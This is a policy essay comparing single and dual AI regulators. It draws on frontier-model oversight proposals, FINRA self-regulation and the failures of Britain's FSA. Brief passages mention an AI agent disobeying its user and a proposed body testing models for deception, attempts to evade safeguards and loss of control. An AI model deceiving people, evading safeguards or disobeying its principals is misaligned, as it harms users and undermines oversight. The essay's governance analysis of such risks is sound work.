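Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power and communications systems. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments fail to co-operate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

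Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Covid shows that disruption can spread around the world, but not that recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, although she accepts that the methods still need a lot of work. The case for a single regulator does not depend on a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that falls short of an existential one, and preventing that would be reason enough for a regulator to act.

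If Kasirzadeh's scenario had two regulators in 2039, the consumer AI regulator would have thousands of files on identity theft and fake videos, most of them closed. The systemic AI regulator would have tested the leading models for their ability to attack power grids, but the law would bar it from looking at fraud and propaganda. Neither would be responsible for checking whether citizens would still believe an emergency broadcast. She calls this kind of gap "the risk fragmentation problem". Separate ways of assessing risk can leave blind spots in which dangers accumulate unnoticed.

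The main reply is that separate regulators could share their data. Kasirzadeh's diagnosis helps the case for one regulator, but her proposal is closer to having several that share information. She wants a network of oversight bodies, each watching a sector and passing on signs of emerging risks, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She also wants centralised oversight of advanced AI development to deal with decisive risks.

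Agencies can share only what they have recorded. If a caseworker records an AI agent's disobedience only as an unwanted purchase, other agencies won't learn that the agent disobeyed. Confidentiality laws may also prevent agencies from sharing files. But the 2040 scenario is also a problem for supporters of a single regulator, because much of it lies outside any plausible AI agency's remit. No such agency would control unemployment policy, currency blocs or a government's surveillance of its own citizens. If preventing a collapse requires one regulator to control all its causes, merging two AI agencies would not be nearly enough. A more realistic lesson is that someone should have a legal duty to look for harms that are building up, with access to everyone's records. Either a division of a single agency or a small office serving several could do this.

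### Public trust

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded American standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. Nguyen and his co-authors, writing about this plan, warned that people would have little faith in a body that looked into "only what companies and security agencies fear" and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They thought allied governments would also be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards.

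The article offers no survey to support its prediction about the public, but the prediction is plausible. If a regulator for catastrophic risks ordered a company to switch off a product that millions of people relied on, its reasons might have to stay classified. People might be more willing to believe the regulator if it had already got refunds for their neighbours. A separate consumer AI regulator would get people the same refunds, but the trust it earned would not extend to the agency giving the order.

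If a government first sets up a regulator for catastrophic risks and promises a consumer regulator later, it may never create the second. A joint mandate for a single regulator would put both jobs into the same law.

Nguyen and his co-authors do not call for a single regulator. They would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, and protect funding for assessments of rights such as privacy. The RAND Corporation, which has long experience of classified research, could carry out evaluations with civil rights specialists. They would also separate setting safety standards, building test equipment and running the tests, and give each its own finances. Their proposal does not divide catastrophic harms from everyday ones, but it shows that a body can examine both without leaving every decision to one manager.

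### Sunstein's commission

Two months later, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, called for one new American agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026). He says the country needs it now because of current risks and growing public concern, and he gives 16 notes on its design, which he calls preliminary, incomplete and tentative.

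He is definite that the commission should be able to investigate, demand regular reports from AI companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". He leans towards five members, because a group would deliberate more and bring in more perspectives. He is unsure whether companies should need a licence, and whether they should pay for the commission. In principle he would like the commission to be independent of the president, but after recent Supreme Court decisions he thinks Congress probably cannot make it so.

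Sunstein never says which harms the commission would cover. The emergency power suggests that catastrophes are included, but fines and regular reports would suit a consumer agency just as well. The three existing agencies he mentions at the start cover different kinds of harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly tries to prevent rare accidents, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deals with everyday wrongs by lenders, and the Environmental Protection Agency handles both chemical accidents and pollution that harms people slowly. He therefore supports creating an AI agency but leaves open whether there should be a second.

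The broad mandate would also affect his suggestion that the commission might generally have to weigh costs and benefits before making rules. Staff could use complaints to estimate both for a rule on refunds, but the result for a rule against a disaster that has never happened would depend almost entirely on a guess about its probability. A commission with both jobs might find refund rules much easier to justify, and so write more of them.

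### One agency with two divisions

A government could try to keep the advantages of a single agency by giving it two divisions, one for catastrophic harms and one for everyday harms, each with its own leader and budget. They would share a testing laboratory and an incident database. The agency's head would settle disputes but could not freely move money or staff between the divisions.

Britain briefly ran its financial regulator in a similar way. In February 2012 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, announced a "twin peaks" model inside the agency. Mondo Visione's *Delivering A Twin Peaks Regulatory Model Within The UK's Financial Services Authority* (2012) records that from 2 April banks, insurers and major investment firms had two groups of supervisors, one prudential and one for conduct. Andrew Bailey led the first and Martin Wheatley the second. From July both men reported directly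 to the chairman, Adair Turner, according to HSF Kramer's *FSA's authorisations move to internal twin peaks* (2012). This shows that an agency can reorganise itself this way quickly. It is little evidence of whether the design lasts, because the two units were preparing to become separate regulators and did so a year later.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a better example of how one side of an agency can lose out. It regulates medicines and most of the country's food. Researchers cited in Food Safety Magazine's *Food Industry User Fees Could Improve FDA's Ingredients Oversight, Experts Say* argue that the agency neglects food in both its priorities and its budget. Drug companies pay fees that help the FDA review their applications faster, and the number of generic drugs it approved each year more than doubled after it began charging their makers. The researchers want food companies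 to pay new fees too, which Congress would have to approve.

In 2022 an expert panel examined the FDA's food programme and called for stronger leadership and a clearer mission. It did not choose between its proposed options, which included a separate food agency, a deputy commissioner for food, and putting the FDA's commissioner directly in charge of the programme (PBS, *Panel calls for stronger leadership, clearer mission of FDA foods program*).

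An AI agency could develop the same imbalance if frontier developers paid it to test their models before release. The developers would press for quick results, and the agency would hire more testers, while the complaints division waited for the legislature to vote it more money. Everyday harms would then be neglected. If all the money came from taxpayers, complaints might instead draw resources away from testing, as supporters of two regulators expect. The law should therefore set each division's share of the budget, regardless of where the money comes from, and require the legislature's consent before the agency's head can transfer any of it.

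Fixed budgets would not stop the head from giving one division all the best engineers. The law could guarantee each division 40 per cent of the shared laboratory's time and let the head allocate the remaining 20 per cent, leaving some room for emergencies. Each division's leader could also have the right to report directly to the legislature, so that they could complain about a lack of resources without going through the head. Fixed terms would help these leaders speak freely. In the United States, however, a president might be able to dismiss them anyway because of the legal obstacle Sunstein describes, so budget guarantees would matter more there.

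But if neither division can borrow more than a fifth of the laboratory's time, the agency may again run short of testers before a major release. With strong enough safeguards, the agency would closely resemble two agencies that share a building, as in Ireland and Finland. The main difference would be that the agency's head, rather than a minister or the legislature, would settle disputes between the divisions.

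## The case for an industry body or existing agencies

Some people who want AI regulated would rather not create a new public regulator, whether it has one mandate or two. One group would have AI developers fund a private body to write and enforce rules under government supervision, because that body would understand frontier models. Another would leave AI to the agencies that already oversee medicine, employment and banking, because they know the fields in which people use AI.

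### How FINRA works

Most proposals for an industry body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, every brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities, and more than 3,000 have done so. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

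FINRA's rules are binding. A minor change to a rule takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A complete rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect firms and can fine them, make them repay customers, or bar them from the business for good. A broker who objects to a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

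An AI oversight body modeled on today's FINRA would copy a system of self-regulation that the government tightened over decades. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts that in 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review the private bodies' penalties and change their rules.

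### Plans for frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA. He said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent experts would hold a majority on its board.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test how much a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a model, foreign or domestic, would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update the tests, perhaps every quarter, and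 eventually keep some of them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

A month earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, had asked for something firmer. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* bases its proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that certifies aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks.

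If a model failed a biological-weapons test ten days before its launch, the government could forbid the launch under Amodei's plan, but the developer could go ahead anyway in the first stage of Hassabis's plan. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has objected to this and wants a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, was weaker still on this point because its evaluator could never block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

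The two men are closer on who should run the tests. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Thomas, a Harvard law student, argued on the website Lawfare in April that Congress should skip the voluntary stage and make every large developer join one body and follow the same rules. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that spends two extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A statute would also protect members from competition law, which might otherwise forbid rivals to agree on a delay.

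Thomas would have the rules written by the Frontier Model Forum, an association to which most leading developers already belong. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors, and could lend safety researchers to the committees that write the rules. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run more tests. If the developer released the model without finishing them, it could face a fine and the suspension of the model. A new federal agency would approve the rules and have the final say on penalties. The plan therefore still needs a new public regulator, though presumably a smaller one than if the government did the testing itself.

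### Paying your own examiner

The obvious objection is that the companies would be paying their own examiner. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. A bank selling mortgage-backed bonds paid an agency to judge how safe the bonds were, and could try another agency if the first was too strict. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed.

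This comparison fits some of the AI proposals better than others. A broker cannot swap FINRA for a more lenient regulator, and a developer could not escape a single compulsory standards body. But if several private evaluators competed for its business, as they could under Amodei's plan, the developer might well choose the most lenient. Frazier favours competition between evaluators, but with a federal minimum standard and evaluators auditing one another.

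Even a single body would depend on very few companies for its funding. FINRA's average member supplies about 0.03 per cent of its budget. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each supplying about 8 per cent on average. He accepts that this concentrates power, and calls for strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a government agency willing to step in. He also sees an advantage, because a supervisor can watch a dozen companies far more closely than FINRA's 3,000.

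Independent directors may not be a lasting safeguard. In the 1990s, when share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, many Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250 to the dealers, when real competition might have cut that to $125. After the SEC took action over the scandal in 1996, FINRA's predecessor had to give representatives of the public a majority on its board. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry have the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026). If the SEC agrees, FINRA will lose one of the features that make it attractive as a model for AI oversight.

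FINRA's record as an enforcer is not reassuring either. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. In the first year it labelled none, although the consulting firm SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises lawyers who bring securities cases, but it is still hard to explain why FINRA labelled no firms at all.

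Thomas replies that companies can capture any regulator, and that AI developers already influence policy through private lobbying. An industry body would at least bring some of that lobbying into a public process. He adds that the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the advantages of self-regulation outweigh its weaknesses. This is some evidence for self-regulation, but the SEC was judging a system it helps to run.

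Nguyen and colleagues propose separate finances, under which developers could pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of deciding what counts as safe. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, instead proposes that developers jointly own an insurance company that enforces standards and reviews incidents. Developers would have a financial reason to be strict with each other, because one developer's carelessness would cost the others money. But this incentive covers only losses that the insurer can afford to pay. Thomas notes that America's private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, and the government has to cover larger losses.

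### Access and the constitution

A well-funded, independent body would still be of little use if developers decided what it could see. Nguyen and colleagues write that developers currently grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose agreements lasting several years that tie funding to access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. These agreements would also cover models that companies use only internally. Hassabis's plan would miss models that are never released, because its review is tied to a release and begins up to 30 days beforehand.

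A model that passes every test before release might become much more dangerous afterward if its developer connects it to new tools. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's procedures and monitor its models continuously, instead of certifying each model once.

In the United States, an industry body would also face a constitutional problem. Keeping a model off the market could cost a company billions of dollars, and Frazier explains that courts let private bodies help with regulation only if public officials keep ultimate authority. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Supervisors can satisfy the courts by reviewing more decisions, but each review adds delay that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Frazier would let private experts update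 tests and carry out audits freely, and reserve the slow procedures for decisions such as blocking a release.

### The White House plan

The Trump administration came to the idea after a summer of improvising. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*). The order ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the Hoover Institution. But that same month the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, and the company temporarily switched them off. OpenAI agreed to offer its new model only to government-vetted partners until further tests were complete. Neither company had an established procedure to follow.

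Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar one. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal. Officials had apparently not settled what the regulator would test, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do about AI companies. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI had praised Hassabis's plan, as had David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes this kind of regulation. Critics cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* feared that the rules would favor the largest developers because start-ups could not afford to follow them. Thomas considers this a small danger at the frontier, where a model already costs billions of dollars to build.

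By late August officials had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hassabis had hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, but no order appears to have been signed by early December.

One existing self-regulatory organisation has already proposed AI safety standards. American stock exchanges, like FINRA, make rules under SEC supervision, and the Long-Term Stock Exchange filed its proposal with the SEC on 1 December. The standards would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reports, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). This requires no new law. But companies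 choose where to list, so a developer that disliked the standards could go to another exchange.

### One mandate or two?

Copying FINRA would settle who writes the rules, who pays for them and who supervises, but not which harms the rules should prevent. FINRA's rules cover both customer protection and systemic risk, so an AI body modeled on it could have either mandate or both.

Hassabis and Thomas both focus on catastrophic harms, and Thomas explicitly leaves out problems such as job loss and copyright infringement. Another body would then have to deal with everyday harms, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and the country would in effect have two regulators, one of them private. If the industry body took on everyday harms as well, the two kinds of harm would compete for its staff and its board's attention, as they would in a joint public agency. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury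 official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that an industry body could be part of AI regulation, but never all of it.

### Leaving AI to sector agencies

Existing agencies could supply much of the rest. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that listed expertise among the advantages of a standalone AI agency, has also argued for governing AI sector by sector, because AI's risks depend on how people use it. The National Taxpayers Union (2025), an American advocacy group, wants the government to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology.

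An official checking a program that ranks job applicants has to compare how applicants of different races fare, find out whether the scores predict good work, and know what employment law allows. Checking a program that looks for tumours in scans requires knowing how many tumours it misses, what happens to patients after a false alarm, and whether it works on scans from a hospital with older machines. A specialist in large language models might not be able to do either job. Employment and medical regulators already have staff who can, and they have powers that courts have tested.

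But an agency with the right expertise may choose not to use it. American bank regulators have guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, but it leaves out generative AI and AI agents, the systems banks understand least. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticizes this omission.

Sector agencies also have trouble overseeing a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use. Frazier would combine them with industry bodies by creating several "mini-FINRAs", each under an agency that knows the subject. The one for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and the one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small government office, would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing. This arrangement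 would have biologists review biological risks. But Frazier names no supervisor for loss of control, and no existing agency seems a natural choice.

### What coordination forums can do

If many agencies share the oversight of AI, they need to coordinate. *From principles to practice* (Borgogno and Perrazzelli, 2025) gives the example of a financial service that relies on AI and on data from household devices, which could concern the regulators of finance, data protection, competition, telecommunications and intellectual property. Borgogno and Perrazzelli, both Bank of Italy officials, want these regulators to pool their expertise because each has its own core duties and little time to study AI. They also point out that a few companies supply many of the models that financial firms use. A fault in one model could therefore cause trouble in several places, and each regulator might see only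 its own part of the problem.

One of their examples of co-operation is Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct. They publish a joint plan of work, share research and try to keep their guidance consistent. In a pilot that began in 2024, a company with a new product could ask the forum a question and get a joint informal answer. Otherwise, it might have had to approach several regulators separately.

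The forum has no power over its members, however. The financial regulator might want a bank to collect data on its customers' race, to check whether its lending model discriminates, while the data-protection regulator thinks the bank already holds too much personal information. The forum can bring their officials together and may well help them compromise. If they still disagree, each will apply its own law, and the bank may receive contradictory orders. The forum also cannot make a member spend money on a shared problem or give it powers that Parliament has not granted. None of the four members is responsible for preventing biological attacks, so however well they co-operate, none has the job of testing whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

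## Does a single regulator neglect one of its two jobs?

Supporters of two regulators predict that a single agency will neglect whichever job is under less pressure. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is a good test because it did both jobs until 2013 and failed badly at each. Northern Rock, a bank it supervised, suffered a run in September 2007, and the government had to rescue the much larger Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) thirteen months later. Banks had meanwhile sold millions of customers unsuitable insurance on their loans. Senior FSA officials later linked the bank failures to an excessive focus on customers, and the insurance scandal to an excessive focus on banks.

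### Northern Rock

Most high-street banks lend largely out of their customers' deposits, but Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in north-east England, borrowed much of its money from other financial firms. In August 2007 those firms stopped lending, and the bank could not replace the loans that were falling due. A month later depositors queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings.

The FSA's internal auditors then looked at how the agency had supervised Northern Rock since January 2005. The FSA monitored large banks mainly through planned meetings with their senior managers. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reported that supervisors held none of these meetings with Northern Rock in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007 before the crisis broke. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings over the same part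 of 2007.

The supervisors also had the wrong background. Until June 2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurers supervised the bank. The bank then moved to a team whose only other large firm was an insurance group. It was grouped with the other deposit-taking banks in February 2007, when its risky strategy was already well established. Supervisors did not have to give the FSA's risk panels a developed financial analysis of the bank, so the panels could not easily see how much more it depended on borrowed money than its rivals did.

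Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* lists the auditors' four criticisms. Supervisors had not pressed the bank about the weakness in its business model, their managers had not checked their work properly, too few people worked on the bank, and the FSA had not made full use of the information it held. The auditors did not attribute any of these failures to consumer work. They did want more attention to soundness, including liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due. But an agency with no consumer mandate could just as easily have passed a bank from one insurance team to another. The FSA's board also thought that even acceptable supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. The case is therefore good evidence that the FSA neglected a bank, but it only weakly supports the claim that the consumer mandate was the reason.

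### Royal Bank of Scotland

RBS is more informative because the FSA supervised it roughly as planned. According to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), supervisors held 511 meetings with the bank between January 2005 and its failure in October 2008, 119 of them planned. With one notable exception, supervisors did what their managers expected, and the FSA concluded that the approach itself was at fault. Taxpayers put £45.5 billion of new capital into the bank, and by December 2011 their shares were worth about £20 billion.

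At the end of 2007 RBS had 226,400 employees and operated in more than 50 countries. The FSA had seven people supervising it at the start of 2005 and the equivalent of four and a half in October 2007, when RBS and its partners completed their takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The figure includes a half because the FSA had merged its RBS and Barclays teams. One person covered investment banking at both banks. When that person left in September 2007, a colleague did the work on top of another job until the FSA found a replacement at the end of April 2008.

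These few supervisors checked both the bank's soundness and its treatment of customers. They spent much of their time on Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative that required each firm to show, with documents and examples, that it treated customers fairly at every stage, from product design to after-sales service. Firms had to meet deadlines in March and December 2008, so the supervisors were reviewing files on fairness in the same months that RBS was running short of capital.

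The agency's leaders had similar priorities. Between January 2006 and July 2007, seven of the 400 items that the FSA's board discussed or received reports on concerned the soundness of banks: one of the 61 major topics it discussed, one of the 110 other items reported by the chief executive, and five of the 229 reported by the managing director responsible for the big retail banks. Two of the seven concerned the rival bids by Barclays and RBS for ABN AMRO, and the board discussed how to share responsibilities with the Dutch regulator, not whether a takeover would be too risky. In November 2005 the board's risk committee considered six dangers in detail, including the mis-selling of pensions and an outbreak of avian flu, but not the failure of a bank.

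This is unusually direct evidence that a joint regulator's attention shifted towards customers, though it has limits. The minutes recorded topics and conclusions but not everything people said, and some directors remembered talking informally about risks to the banks, which they had thought manageable. Counting agenda items also gives a five-minute report the same weight as a two-hour debate. But seven out of 400 is so few that fuller minutes would probably not change the conclusion much.

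Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, accepted the criticism. In *The Turner Review* of March 2009, he wrote that the balance between conduct and prudential regulation now looked "biased" towards conduct, at least for banks. In his foreword to the 2011 report, he added that having both responsibilities had created a danger that attention would shift away from prudential issues when markets seemed calm. Michael Taylor had predicted much the same in 1995. The FSA also had many reasons to focus on customers, because it was dealing with the aftermath of several mis-selling scandals and regulated the conduct of tens of thousands of small firms.

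A regulator with no consumer duties might still have missed the danger at RBS. In 2006 and 2007 the FSA's specialists in bank soundness spent much of their time on Basel II, a new set of international capital rules. Basel II allowed large banks to use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and the FSA had to approve the models. A bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred. Although this was prudential work rather than consumer protection, it did nothing to make RBS safer.

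The capital rules were also far too weak. The FSA later estimated that RBS's best-quality capital at the end of 2007, under the tougher definitions that followed the crisis, was about 2 per cent of its risk-adjusted assets. The new standard for a bank like RBS was 9.5 per cent. A prudential regulator with plenty of staff could have fully enforced the old rules and still left RBS nearly as fragile.

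The FSA's treatment of insurers also makes it hard to argue that a joint regulator always puts protecting customers ahead of soundness. Turner pointed out that the FSA had made major improvements to the prudential regulation of insurance companies between 2002 and 2004. These followed the failure at Equitable Life. The FSA took soundness much more seriously in the industry that had recently had a disaster than in the one that had not. If regulators focus on the last scandal, a joint AI regulator could neglect catastrophic risks, because it may have no earlier catastrophe to remind it of them.

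### Payment protection insurance

The history of payment protection insurance (PPI) shows that customers were not well protected under the FSA, which suggests that the regulator had not simply chosen customers over soundness.

PPI covers loan repayments if the borrower cannot work, for example because of an accident. Some borrowers need it, but many who bought it did not. Georgosouli's *Payment Protection Insurance (PPI) Misselling* describes a healthy man whose family could help him if he lost his job, but who is told that his car loan will cost more unless he takes the insurance. Other borrowers never learned that their loan came with a policy.

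Banks and other lenders sold PPI widely from 1990 to 2009, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling*. The FSA began regulating it in 2005. In a speech reported in Sinclair's *Wheatley waves goodbye to 'old way of doing things'*, Martin Wheatley, then the head of the FSA's conduct division, pointed out that the regulator had acted almost at once, but admitted that the action was "not bold enough". *City regulator* (Anker, 2012) reports that the largest fine between 2005 and 2010 was £7 million, against the lender Alliance & Leicester, and that most were far smaller. The FSA did not order lenders to refund victims automatically until December 2010.

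The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over in 2013, later counted more than 32.4 million complaints about PPI. By the time the FCA published its final report on the complaints deadline, firms had paid over £38 billion in redress, more than 5,000 times the largest of those early fines.

Wheatley gave the opposite explanation to Turner's. He told Anker that the FSA had "focused more on bank stability, so some aspects got left behind". The agency also conceded that the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008 had left it with too few resources to protect consumers.

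The two men could both be right about different years. Until the summer of 2007 the board hardly discussed the soundness of banks, and after that it was closely involved in overseeing the agency's response to the crisis. The crisis may explain why the FSA was slow to order refunds for PPI, but not why its first two years of work on PPI achieved so little. Lenders were mis-selling PPI from 2005 to 2007, when consumer issues filled the board's agenda. Wheatley was also about to run the new conduct regulator, so he had some reason to tell the public that separation would solve the problem.

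Another of his explanations seems more convincing. He said the FSA had been too concerned with compliance and had never understood how profitable PPI was, so it imposed fines that banks could easily afford. In January 2012 a committee of MPs complained of a "box-ticking culture" (MoneySavingExpert, *MPs call for stronger financial regulation*, 2012). Georgosouli also blames weak deterrence, along with poor use of data and the way a flexible principle of fair treatment became a set of rules. The FSA was slow in other areas too. A consumer panel that reviewed its work on PPI, fee-charging bank accounts and sales incentives found that it had often acted too late despite serious concerns (Culley, in *FCA needs to be much smarter than the FSA*).

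PPI is also an imperfect example of a single regulator, because a separate agency, the Office of Fair Trading, regulated consumer credit until 2014. When someone borrowed to pay for the insurance, one agency regulated the loan and another regulated the policy. Georgosouli says this split caused needless overlaps and inconsistencies.

Even so, PPI should have been an ideal case for a joint regulator. Clive Briault, the FSA official who defended the single-regulator model, had expected supervisors to learn more by looking at a whole firm. Supervisors who check a bank's soundness need to know where its profits come from, and those who protect its customers should be suspicious if a small add-on to a loan earns enormous profits. At the FSA these people worked in the same team, and were sometimes the same person, yet the agency apparently did not make the connection. The banks eventually paid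 the compensation out of their own money, so the mis-selling damaged their finances as well.

### Light-touch politics

The FSA used a similar method for both jobs. According to Turner, it rested on the belief that markets mostly correct themselves and that a firm's own managers are best placed to judge its risks. Supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had the right committees, controls and procedures, and seldom questioned how it made its money. From 2006 a bank that seemed well run and co-operative could earn a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision. RBS received one. The FSA had given it a list of 42 problems to deal with in 2005, but by 2007 the list had shrunk to 16. A bank with good paperwork could do well under this system whether supervisors were examining its capital or its sales practices.

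Politicians encouraged this. In May 2005 Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained in a speech that heavy-handed supervision was getting in the way of business, and Gordon Brown, the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure Blair, citing as evidence of restraint that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The law also required the FSA to consider the competitiveness of Britain's financial industry, which gave it a reason to go easy on banks in both jobs.

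The FSA later argued that if its leaders had proposed tougher capital rules or limits on banks' growth before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have faced an outcry about damage to London. The letter to Blair supports this account, though the FSA had an interest in sharing the blame. A separate prudential regulator would have answered to the same ministers and probably shared the same faith in markets. The Netherlands already had one inside its central bank, but the government still had to rescue large banks in 2008.

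More staff would not necessarily have solved the problem either. *The Turner Review* noted that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, kept more than 30 people on site at a bank of Citibank's size, and that other agencies sent more. Yet America's approach had been no better at preventing bank failures.

Political pressure for light-touch regulation explains why the FSA trusted firms too much in both its jobs. Its competing mandates help explain what its board discussed in calm years, but the agenda alone is not evidence that a board that discussed only banks would have trusted them less.

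### American mortgages before 2010

The United States had several regulators that each did both jobs. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision each checked the soundness of a group of banks or savings institutions and enforced consumer law at many of them. A bank could change regulators by changing its charter, the licence under which it operates.

In 1994 Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, which gave the Federal Reserve the additional job of prohibiting mortgage practices that it found unfair or deceptive. The power covered every mortgage lender, including independent companies that no federal agency regularly examined. This coverage made the power unusually valuable, because those companies made about half of all subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit records.

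If a family borrows $200,000 over 30 years at 7 per cent and the rate rises to 10 per cent after two years, the monthly payment jumps from about $1,330 to about $1,740. A lender that plans to sell the loan within weeks may check only that the family can afford the initial payment. The Federal Reserve could have required every lender to check that the family could afford the higher one.

The Federal Reserve did very little with the power for years. In 2001 it extended the law's strictest protections to more high-cost loans, and its economists thought these might cover as many as 38 per cent of subprime loans. But lenders trimmed their rates and fees to stay just below the thresholds, and Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the new rules had covered only about 1 per cent. In July 2008 the Federal Reserve finally required lenders to check whether borrowers with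 higher-priced mortgages could repay them. By then most subprime lenders had gone out of business.

The Federal Reserve's consumer work had to compete with monetary policy and bank supervision, which brought its leaders far more prestige. But its chairman, Alan Greenspan, was also known to distrust regulation. Around 2000 Edward Gramlich, another member of its board, suggested sending examiners into the consumer-lending companies that banking groups owned. Greenspan opposed this, and later said that abuses at so many small lenders would have been very hard to detect. He might have left the power unused even if consumer protection had been his only job.

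The OCC went further and stopped states from acting. Georgia had passed a strict law against abusive mortgages in 2002, and other states had similar laws. In January 2004 the OCC declared that national banks, which it supervised, did not have to obey state laws that obstructed or restricted their lending. It instead offered a weaker federal standard that forbade banks to lend mainly on the value of a home without considering whether the borrower could repay.

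The OCC argued that a bank operating across the country needed one set of rules, and that most abusive loans came from lenders it did not supervise. It could be tough on banks that cheated customers, and in 2000 it made Providian, a credit-card bank, pay at least $300 million to customers the bank had misled. But fees from national banks paid for nearly all of the OCC's budget, and larger banks paid more. Freedom from state law was a good reason to choose a national charter. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC's American bank switched to national charters in 2004. They may have had reasons beyond mortgage law, but their moves increased the OCC's income.

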